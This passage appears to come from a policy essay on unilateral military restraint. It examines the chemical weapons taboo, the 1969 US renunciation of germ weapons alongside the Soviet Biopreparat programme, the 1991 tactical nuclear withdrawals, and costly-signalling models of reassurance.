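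The theory also doesn't explain why fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas but little else. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities and sank each other's merchant ships, though each could expect the same in return. Restraint on gas should have been especially unstable, because gas worked best in a surprise attack. General Ochsner, who headed Germany's chemical warfare effort, argued that the attacker had the advantage even when both sides were equally well prepared. Under those conditions, Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack should have pushed one side to use gas first.

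### The taboo

The political scientist Richard Price, who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, thinks that people had to see gas as a separate kind of weapon before they could dread it more than fire bombs. He and Tannenwald trace this perception to a series of accidents. The Hague ban, adopted before gas weapons existed, gave later negotiators something to reaffirm. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby in Britain and America exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and save chemical warfare departments from closure. This frightened people so much that governments tried again to ban gas.

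At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a panel of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on first use instead. The treaty containing the ban never came into force because France objected to its rules on submarines, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol.

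On this account, states will refrain from using gas even when nobody can retaliate, and a state that does use it will deny or excuse the act instead of defending the weapon. Price and Tannenwald find that defences of gas itself did fade. When the US Senate debated the Protocol in the 1920s, Senator David Reed argued that it was kinder to blind an enemy for an hour than to stab him or riddle him with shrapnel, but Italy made no such argument when it later used gas in Ethiopia.

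The taboo did not protect the Ethiopians from Italian gas. Price and Tannenwald reply that it had always been a rule among states that considered themselves civilised, and they quote Italy's claim that Ethiopia was unworthy of that rank. This describes Italy's argument fairly, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any pattern will fit if restraint in Korea is evidence of the taboo and gas in Ethiopia is evidence of its limits. Britain's wartime decisions are also poor evidence for a taboo. Britain kept quiet about Italian and Japanese use of gas because it feared the military consequences of speaking up, whereas a government acting on moral revulsion would have wanted publicity.

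### What the armed forces wanted

In his article and in a book, *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Governments condemned all three as inhumane between the wars, but only the restraint on gas survived. A difference in the stakes cannot explain this, because the same enemies faced all three choices in the same war.

Legro's explanation is military culture, by which he means an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that favours a weapon will treat an accident as an enemy provocation and press for escalation, while one that dislikes the weapon will explain the accident away.

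| | German forces | British forces | What happened between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Central to the U-boat service's plans | The Royal Navy thought little of them | Germany had largely dropped its limits by October 1939, Britain by spring 1940 |
| Bombing of cities | Less central to the air force's plans | Central to the RAF's plans | Britain answered an accidental raid on London by bombing Berlin |
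| Gas | The army thought it slowed an advance | The army disliked it and the RAF preferred other bombs | Neither side used it against the other |

The submarine war shows how this could happen against a leader's wishes. Hitler hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and America, so he ordered his submarines to obey the rules protecting merchant and passenger ships. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Its commander, Lemp, claimed that the ship had been zigzagging and had no lights on, but both claims were false, and the evening was clear. Legro blames the submarine service, which taught its crews to be aggressive and explained the rules to them only on the eve of war. A British submarine, by contrast, held its fire when it had a chance to torpedo a German liner.

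Neither the British nor the German army wanted to use gas. British officers remembered how civilian chemists had interfered in the First World War, and they looked down on technical weapons. The German army planned to win by fast encirclement, and gas would have burdened its supply lines and left it with casualties who needed intensive care.

This explanation is weakest for Germany late in the war. Planners generally thought that gas favoured the side trying to slow down a fast-moving enemy, and by 1944 that side was Germany. The German army had also been sceptical of gas in the First World War, but agreed to try it once trench warfare had stopped the army from moving. Legro concedes that German restraint may seem surprising, given the threat to the country's survival and Hitler's contempt for many norms. Fear that Allied bombers might drop gas on German cities explains this restraint better.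 A comparison of Britain and Germany also does not explain the gas attacks in Ethiopia and China.

Price and Tannenwald could also object that an army's dislike of gas needs explaining. They think legal and moral opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon, and so left armies unprepared to use it. But Legro's evidence suggests that the British Army's dislike had little to do with morality, since its officers complained about chemists and complicated battlefields. If either military culture or the taboo was the main reason for restraint, a state could keep the restraint even if its rival did not.

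### Was gas worth using?

Price and Tannenwald argue that armed forces never agreed that gas was of little use, and often rated it highly. This counts against the simpler view that states gave it up because it depended on the wind and was a burden to transport. British records support them. According to a 1939 review, chemical troops could be expected to do more in the next war than they had in the last, and after trials that December the British concluded that they had "a potential weapon of great value". The weapon's failings cannot explain the Hague ban either, because delegates adopted it before anyone had the weapon.

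This refutes the claim that gas was useless, but gas may have been useful mainly against people without protection. Price and Tannenwald say that, of all the recent innovations in offensive warfare, gas was the easiest to defend against. Ethiopia was poorly equipped to protect its soldiers and could not retaliate, so its case cannot show whether the European powers spared one another because they feared retaliation or because gassing troops with masks would have gained them little.

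The Pacific war is harder for the sceptics to explain, because gas would have been valuable there and the United States did not use it. But the Americans had other ways to clear caves, and they won without gas. Because the major powers could do without gas, their restraint is weak evidence that they would give up a weapon their plans depended on, and British bombing is a reason not to assume that they would.

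### Iraq and the ban without conditions

Iraq used gas against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s. NTI notes that the Protocol implicitly excludes civil wars, so it did not cover the attacks on the Kurds. Iraq did not admit using gas until the last year of the war with Iran. Even then, its leaders said they supported the general rule against gas but claimed a right to defend their territory. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they saw things differently because they lived on a civilised and peaceful continent.

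Price and Tannenwald see this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger since 1915. Germany had disputed that gas was especially cruel, whereas Iraq asked only for an exception. They are right about what a government could say in public, but the change in argument did not protect the Iranians whom Iraq gassed. And if other states had accepted Iraq's excuse, any government that felt threatened could have used it.

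Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons. This rules out retaliation in kind, and it applies to attacks on non-members as well as members. Members must also destroy their stocks and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and they cannot attach reservations to the Convention's articles. The OPCW has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not among them, so the members have given up the right to use gas against three well-armed countries that have made no such promise under the Convention. A member may still withdraw at 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

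Many Arab governments opposed the Convention at first because Israel had an undeclared nuclear arsenal. Price and Tannenwald point out that these governments objected to giving up one weapon of mass destruction while Israel and the Western powers kept another, but did not defend the use of gas. They were asking for reciprocity that covered nuclear as well as chemical weapons.

The Convention also provides a partial test of the retaliation theory. A state that has destroyed its gas can no longer retaliate with gas, so if that threat had been the main restraint, gas should have returned to the battlefield as stockpiles disappeared. It has not returned in wars between major powers, but those powers can still retaliate with conventional or nuclear weapons, so fear of retaliation remains.

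### Syria

On 21 August 2013 the Syrian government fired rockets filled with poison gas into Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic newspaper, reports that the attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, mostly women and children. That autumn Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the civil war denied using gas, governments and the public were outraged, and Syria joined the Convention. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, added that the gas had moved outside powers to act when more than 100,000 casualties had not.

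The different reaction to gas is good evidence that governments regard it as a separate category of weapon. Syria's decision to join the Chemical Weapons Convention is weaker evidence, because the United States was threatening air strikes at the time. The attacks also continued after Syria joined. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

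Syria had also kept some of its weapons. In May 2026, with help from the government that replaced Assad's, the OPCW found a large quantity that Assad had never declared. The newspaper's English edition reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities* that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. As one would expect given the taboo, Assad's government had denied everything and surrendered much of its stockpile, but it had also kept gassing people who could not retaliate with gas.

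### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the best-supported accusations concern CS, a tear gas. The Convention allows police to use it but forbids it "as a method of warfare". According to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*, Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where drones or artillery can hit them.

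In May 2024 the OPCW called Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked it to examine physical evidence. The OPCW (2024) received a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench near Illinka, and two laboratories found the tear gas CS. The OPCW (2025) again confirmed CS in samples from three incidents in October 2024. In June 2025 it reported CS in seven more samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*. None of these reports assigned blame. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the organisation's explanation that its mandate was never to establish where the grenades came from.

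In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, assisted by the OPCW, became the first to connect the gas to the Russian military, according to Quell (2026) in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. The investigation examined one attack from September 2024 and relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which investigators say shows a drone dropping the grenade. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*), while the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards.

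The presence of CS near the front is therefore well established. The attribution to Russia is plausible, but comes from an investigation led by one of the belligerents. The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop the alleged use and asked for the OPCW to use its own mechanisms to identify the perpetrators.

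Chloropicrin is more serious, because it is a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using it. Russia accuses Ukraine of the same. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, reports that Russia gave the OPCW information about chloropicrin munitions that Ukraine supposedly used on 6 January and 17 April 2026. The OPCW's three rounds of laboratory findings concern CS, so they support neither accusation.

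Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 cases of Russian munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022, up from about 4,600 by November 2024. If that count is roughly right, the taboo has done little to protect Ukrainian soldiers from tear gas. It may still be restraining the use of deadlier agents, since there is no public proof that either army has used nerve gas on the battlefield. Russia's denials also fit Price's account, but Russia gives up very little by making them.

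Ukraine told the OPCW's Executive Council that its forces do not use tear gas grenades against the Russians. Russia disputes this. If the claim is true, Ukraine is keeping a restraint that Russia breaks almost daily, although Ukraine could easily obtain the same grenades. It may have practical reasons as well as moral ones, since it depends on weapons and money from governments that condemn using tear gas in war, and would probably lose more by offending them than it could gain by using the grenades.

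The Geneva Protocol's old reservations, under which a state promised to avoid lethal gas only as long as its enemy did, would have been difficult to apply in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine recorded 323 chemical attacks in one month of autumn 2024 but could identify the substance in only 15, partly because it lacked hundreds of detectors that cost at least $100,000 each. A state that had made such a promise would often not have known whether it still applied.

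## Germ weapons: the American renunciation of 1969 and the Soviet violation

In 1969 the United States gave up germ weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them but secretly built the largest germ weapons programme any country has had. The case is a hard test of adopting a restraint unilaterally, but a narrow one, because the United States had little wish to use the weapon it gave up and neither country was deciding whether to start a war.

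### Nixon's decision

American officials had once taken germ weapons more seriously. In 1946 two advisers told President Truman that the country must be ready to wage "atomic and biological warfare if necessary", according to slides on the Soviet programme by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. In the 1960s the American military released live pathogens over the Pacific in large trials.

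In 1969 President Nixon's National Security Council spent six months reviewing American policy on chemical and biological warfare. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive germ programme, but the review found that it offered no compelling military advantage. On 25 November Nixon said that germ weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and announced that the United States would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence.

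In the same statement, Nixon promised that the United States would not use lethal gas first, but he kept the stockpile to retaliate, as many parties to the Geneva Protocol did. For germ weapons, he kept no right to retaliate in kind and made no demands of the Soviet Union.

The announcement left open whether the United States would also give up toxins, which are poisons, such as botulinum, that living organisms produce. Because toxins are not themselves alive, the army could have classed them as chemicals and kept them. It would then have gone on growing bacteria to harvest the poison, and a foreign observer could hardly have told its factory from one making germ weapons. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins too, however they were made.

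The army disposed of its agents and munitions between 1970 and 1972 while American and foreign reporters watched. Britain had apparently given up its own germ weapons in the late 1950s, but had not told anyone.

### Why Washington did not wait for Moscow

The Pacific trials had shown that germs could kill on a very large scale. The doubts about their military value concerned timing and control. Germs take days to make people ill, so a commander who needed an airfield out of action by morning had better weapons. Germs may also spread to the attacker's own side, and their effects depend on the weather.

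The United States also had nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that it would use them against anyone who attacked it with germs. But a germ attack can look like a natural outbreak, and a government that is unsure whether it has been attacked will hesitate to retaliate. An American germ arsenal would not have solved this problem, because retaliating with germs would have required the same certainty.

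The third reason was the fear that germ weapons would spread. Jonathan Tucker, who studied the decision in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), made this argument in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" that would let much weaker countries threaten the United States. On this view, Nixon gave up the weapons partly to persuade other governments that they were not worth having, although the American trials suggested otherwise. Tucker also pointed to the heavy criticism the United States had received for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

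These reasons made restraint the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did. If Moscow also gave up its germ weapons, the United States would lose an arsenal it didn't expect to use and face one fewer threat. If Moscow kept them, the United States could still threaten a nuclear response, and it would no longer be advertising a cheap weapon to poorer countries. Its exposed payoff was therefore higher than its payoff from staying armed, which is the condition for acting alone against an armed rival. But the argument depends on the nuclear deterrent, and a country without one might have chosen differently.

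### A treaty without inspection

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning germ weapons separately from gas. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two countries removed the British draft's ban on research. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members may also keep germs for protective or other peaceful uses, in quantities those uses justify. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so a visitor who sees one learns little about its purpose.

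Nixon probably could not have won inspections by keeping the American germ arsenal to bargain with. Soviet governments of the time also refused on-site inspection in nuclear agreements, where the United States had given up nothing in advance. Washington barely wanted its germ weapons, so they would probably have given him little leverage.

### Biopreparat

Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from defectors, a few Soviet papers and the scientists whom Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed for their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the official archives are closed and that Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme.

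The Soviet programme began in 1928, and by the late 1960s it was doing badly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two probable reasons. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary, and the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had crippled Soviet biology by persuading Stalin to suppress genetics. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the programme, claimed that the military command had considered closing it.

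Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, helped to revive the Soviet germ programme. He wanted money for molecular biology, a field in which the Soviet Union was far behind. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, was his ally in the military. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the Convention.

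Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation, ran much of the expanded programme. CISSM estimates that 15 per cent of its work was genuinely civilian, done for cover. Some employees heard that the secret work was defensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, only 30 of the 4,200 staff had clearance to know that the work was offensive, although Domaradskij thought anyone could have guessed.

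Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health together had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that the programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Seven or eight factories were ready to start production before a major war and could together have made thousands of tons of agent within a year. Biopreparat's scientists also developed strains of anthrax and plague that resisted several antibiotics.

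The Soviet weapons were less advanced than the research behind them. Leitenberg found that the stockpile still consisted of natural strains in 1990, and that the bombers meant to deliver it could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. Europe and China were within range. If the American renunciation left anyone exposed, it was mainly America's allies.

### Sverdlovsk and the admission of 1992

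In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over a residential district and six villages, and at least 68 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. When the Carter and Reagan administrations protested, the Soviet foreign ministry accused them of harming the Convention and destroying détente.

The cover story began to collapse in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translated Soviet papers that show officials arguing about how to respond. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. Defence Minister Yazov objected that this would contradict all previous Soviet claims that the country had never had such weapons, and the ministry gave way.

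Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow about the programme on as many as 15 occasions. Leitenberg concludes from Politburo documents that Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had run an offensive programme in breach of the Convention. That September Russia agreed to let the United States and Britain into its military laboratories.

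The agreement was reciprocal, and Russian negotiators used this to stall. They demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad and insisted on settling rules and definitions before anyone visited a Russian military site. The talks ended in 1996 without opening the Russian military laboratories. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia went back to saying the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

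### Did Moscow believe the renunciation?

Every former weapons scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where the KGB claimed that the United States was still developing germ weapons. CISSM notes that the KGB never showed Biopreparat's scientists any evidence. Some scientists dismissed the claim as a crude appeal to patriotism.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that the Americans were turning over to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so he saw buildings much as the army had left them. Even a finished cancer laboratory might not have persuaded him, because the Soviets claimed that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. The United States could not disprove this by opening more buildings, and a state that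 claimed to have restrained its AI would have a similar problem.

American intelligence made the problem worse. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the army used double agents, including the Soviet military intelligence officer Dmitri Polyakov, to mislead Moscow about American chemical and germ weapons. After Nixon's announcement these agents claimed that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of the year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, examined whether the deception had backfired.

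The evidence on the deception's effect is mixed. In their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the Convention. He had interviewed Soviet officials and senior scientists, and had found no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. Papers that late are weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971. The interviews are better evidence, but few of the people who made the decision were available.

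Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told others. Smirnov could then have used the supposed American programme to win over sceptical generals, who could not check whether it existed. CISSM lists a different motive, that Soviet leaders knew the Americans had stopped and saw a chance to gain an advantage.

Better proof of the renunciation might have reassured Soviet officials who doubted it, but it would have encouraged those who wanted to exploit it. Many lower-ranking officials probably believed that the Americans still had a germ weapons programme, while those who promoted the expansion of the Soviet programme had other reasons for it. Nobody can be certain while the archives stay closed. As late as May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, told Gorbachev that the Americans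 had a programme too.

### Did the restraint fail?

If the purpose was to make the Soviet Union follow, the renunciation failed. But it is doubtful that keeping the weapons would have worked better. The Soviet programme had continued throughout the years when the United States had germ weapons, and American work had often helped it. In 1967 a secret Soviet decree cited American progress as a reason for matching preparations. Soviet engineers appear to have copied American bomblet designs from carelessly published reports, and almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme. If the United States had kept its arsenal, Smirnov's false argument that it still had one would have been true.

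Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may have strengthened, for a time, the Soviet officers who thought germ weapons were useless, before Smirnov and Ovchinnikov prevailed.

The Convention deserves more blame, because it let the Soviet Union pose as a law-abiding member for nearly two decades, and Western governments could not prove otherwise until people defected. Those governments may also have trusted the Convention too much. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries were poorly prepared for germ attacks on their livestock and crops. A state can give up a weapon and still prepare for an enemy who has it, so this lack of preparation came more from complacency than from restraint.

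The first reason to call the renunciation a success is that it did the United States little harm. No enemy attacked the country with germs, and it did not return to making germ weapons when it learned the truth about Biopreparat. This is good evidence that a state can keep a restraint while a rival violates it on a huge scale. It is weaker evidence that doing so is safe, because the two countries never fought a war in which the Soviet weapons might have been used.

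The claim that the norm spread is harder to assess. More than 185 states have joined the Convention, but membership alone proves little, since the Soviet Union was a founding member and violated it. Iraq and South Africa both had germ weapons programmes in the 1980s, the kind of proliferation American planners had feared. Still, all three governments hid their programmes. For the Soviet Union, secrecy was a military disadvantage, because it could not deter anyone with weapons it could not admit to having.

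From 1995 to 2001, members of the Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States had given up germ weapons without waiting for other countries, but in 2001 it rejected the inspections that might have shown whether they had done the same. It argued that the protocol would expose military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats.

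## The nuclear withdrawals of 1991: unilateral steps that were answered

In the autumn of 1991 the United States again gave up a class of weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and this time the Soviet Union followed within eight days. These were tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells and depth charges. Neither government promised not to start a war, so the case bears only indirectly on aggression, but it does bear on whether one state's restraint can prompt another's.

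### Eight days

In August 1991, Communist hardliners briefly removed Mikhail Gorbachev from power. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* attributes President George H. W. Bush's response to the break-up of the Eastern bloc and the fear that the Kremlin would lose control of its warheads.

In a case study for the National Defense University, former American official Susan Koch describes how a small group put the American package together in about three weeks. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, her shorter account, adds that close allies and the Soviet Union heard about it only hours before Bush's speech on 27 September. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but only two of his proposals, one for talks and one for a formal agreement on long-range weapons, required it to reciprocate. The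 United States would carry out the rest whatever the Soviet Union did.

Gorbachev telephoned Bush on 5 October with his own list of steps. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and enlarged the list in January 1992 on behalf of newly independent Russia.

| Tactical weapons | American pledge | Soviet and Russian pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all, about 2,150 | Destroy all |
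| Nuclear landmines | None | Destroy all |
| Weapons on ships and attack submarines | Bring ashore, destroy many and store the rest | Bring ashore, destroy a third and store the rest |
| Anti-aircraft missile warheads | None | Destroy half |
| Bombs for shorter-range aircraft | None (some stayed in Europe) | Destroy half |

Both sides also took their long-range bombers off alert, along with 450 American and 503 Soviet long-range missiles.

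The withdrawals were quick. By May 1992 the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics had gone to Russia, and by July the Americans had brought home all the weapons they had promised to withdraw from abroad. NTI estimates that the pledges took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals so far. The number is uncertain because Moscow has never published its total, and outside estimates for 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. That October, the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed an Arms Control Association estimate that the Soviet Union would destroy or store 13,000 of its 27,000 warheads, but this included some long-range ones. Stored warheads are also out of service, but their owner can bring them back.

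The pledges bound the two governments politically but not legally, and without inspections neither could check the other's warheads. Sokov and Potter point out in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that leaders could act without asking a legislature. This allowed them to move quickly. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two countries had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

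### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had worked out a method for such exchanges thirty years earlier. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. It works as follows:

1. A state announces a small concession in advance and explains that it is part of a plan to reduce tension.
2. It carries out the concession on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing.
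3. It invites the rival to answer but lets the rival choose how.
4. It keeps its ability to retaliate, so that a rival who takes advantage gains little.
5. If the rival answers, the state makes a larger concession. If not, it can make another small one, preferably of a different kind.

Burgess and Burgess, who write about conflict resolution, allow for a second or even a third attempt after a rival has ignored the first. One of Osgood's examples was close to a restraint on aggression. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper's report of a talk he gave, the United States could make its early warning system work in both directions, letting the Soviets see for themselves that no American attack was coming.

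Bush followed much of this scheme. He announced his steps, began them at once, invited a response, and kept thousands of long-range warheads in case the response was hostile. But his first step was enormous, and Osgood would have started much smaller. The exchange was also nearly over by February 1992, so it is poor evidence for the slow build-up of trust that GRIT is supposed to produce.

### Kydd's costly reassurance

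Osgood's scheme leaves open how large the first concession should be. An aggressor will make a trivial concession too, to look harmless, but even a peaceful state will not dare to make a ruinous one. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He found that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

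*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a later version of the model, and its payoffs, multiplied by three, are used as an example here. A peaceful state gets 3 if both sides restrain themselves, 2 if it exploits a restrained rival, 1 if neither side shows restraint and 0 if its rival exploits it. A hostile state gets 3 from exploitation and 2 from mutual restraint, and its other payoffs match the peaceful state's. Each state knows its own type and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is peaceful. This is below the peaceful state's assurance threshold of one-half, so in a single round it would not risk restraint.

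Now let them play two rounds, with the payoffs in the first scaled up or down to represent a larger or smaller opening step. Suppose that both sides treat a concession in the first round as proof of peaceful intentions, and a refusal as proof of hostile ones. Over the two rounds, each type can expect these totals:

| Size of first step compared with second round | Peaceful state concedes | Peaceful state refuses | Hostile state concedes | Hostile state refuses |
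|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times | 1.97 | 1.40 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Equal | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 times | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.67 | 6.00 |

In the middle row, a peaceful state that concedes has a one-in-three chance of meeting another peaceful state and getting 3 in both rounds, and a two-in-three chance of meeting a hostile state and getting 0 and then 1. Its average total is 2.67, compared with 2.33 if it refuses. A hostile state could concede in the first round to exploit a trusting rival in the second, but it does better by exploiting its rival straight away. Only peaceful states concede, so a concession proves that a state is peaceful.

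If the first step is the smallest one, a hostile state also does better by conceding, so the concession doesn't distinguish it from a non-hostile state. With the largest step, neither type concedes. On these payoffs, a first step separates the two types if it is worth between two-thirds as much as the second round and twice as much.

Kydd concludes that peaceful states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. This is true in the model, but the range of suitable steps can be very narrow. If each side thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the other is peaceful, the first step must be worth between 20% and 25% as much as the second round. A government that can only guess at its rival's payoffs would need luck to choose a step within that range.

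Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicts. Peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the concessions when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest, so a concession at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was peaceful. But when trust started at one in three, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Governments may behave differently from students, though it is hard to see why people with more to lose would be more trusting.

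### Was Bush's step costly?

Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev, and it fits him well. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units. The Soviet Union would have wanted to keep those units if it meant to invade West Germany, but could spare them if it meant only to defend itself.

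Bush's withdrawals were a weaker signal, because an American government with aggressive plans could have given up the nuclear artillery shells just as easily. NATO had planned to use them to stop a Soviet advance through Germany, but by September 1991 Germany had united and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance, had dissolved.

The better explanation for the Soviet response is that Gorbachev wanted much the same thing as Bush. He too had reason to bring warheads home from republics that were about to leave the Soviet Union, and he no longer had much reason to fear an American attack. Bush's announcement didn't have to convince him that the United States was peaceful, but it probably made it easier for him to act quickly and to go further than he would have alone.

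### The test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

Gorbachev had already tried a unilateral step in 1985, when trust was much lower. On 6 August, forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for five months and asked the United States to stop too. President Reagan refused. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985), he said the United States was behind in perfecting sophisticated weapons and would join a permanent ban only after catching up. Instead, he invited Soviet observers to a test in Nevada.

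In December Gorbachev improved the offer, writing to Reagan that the Soviet Union would welcome American inspectors if the United States joined the moratorium. Time called this a break with 25 years of Soviet refusals. In a statement on 19 December 1985, the White House replied that it first wanted better verification of two older testing treaties. It also pointed out that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium with about 40 explosions (Reagan Library, 1985).

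Gorbachev kept extending the moratorium anyway. In March 1986 he said it would last until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced that the moratorium was over, but after the Chernobyl accident Gorbachev extended it again, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* recounts. In August he extended it to the end of the year. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was mainly trying to reach Reagan's critics in the West. They also noticed how hard he worked to justify the decision to his own public, and suspected he was under pressure to resume testing.

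By December 1986 the Soviet leadership had given in to that pressure. Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), senior officials including the defence minister, proposed in a secret paper to resume testing after the first American test of 1987. They wrote, in a translation from the Wilson Center (1986), that the moratorium had great political importance but that the United States had carried out 23 tests in the meantime. The Soviet government then announced that it could not "show unilateral restraint indefinitely", as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. It ended the moratorium on 5 February 1987 and resumed testing three weeks later.

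### Why one step worked and the other did not

The biggest difference was in what the rival had to give up to reciprocate. In 1991 neither side had much use for its nuclear artillery, whereas in 1985 the Reagan administration wanted to test nuclear weapons. Its officials said that the country needed some test explosions for as long as it had nuclear weapons, and that tests were part of the research into a missile defence in space.

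The moratorium was also a doubtful signal by Kydd's standard. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quotes a British newsletter, Soviet Analyst, on NATO's view that the Soviet Union had finished testing warheads for its two newest long-range missiles before it stopped. If so, it gave up little in the first five months, and an aggressive Soviet government might have done the same. The later extensions were a stronger signal, because Soviet weapons designers waited while the Americans learned from their own tests, but by then the US government had made up its mind.

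Gorbachev departed from Osgood's advice too. He repeated a single offer for a year and a half and would accept only one response. Osgood would have advised him to try something in another field, as Gorbachev eventually did with his troop cuts.

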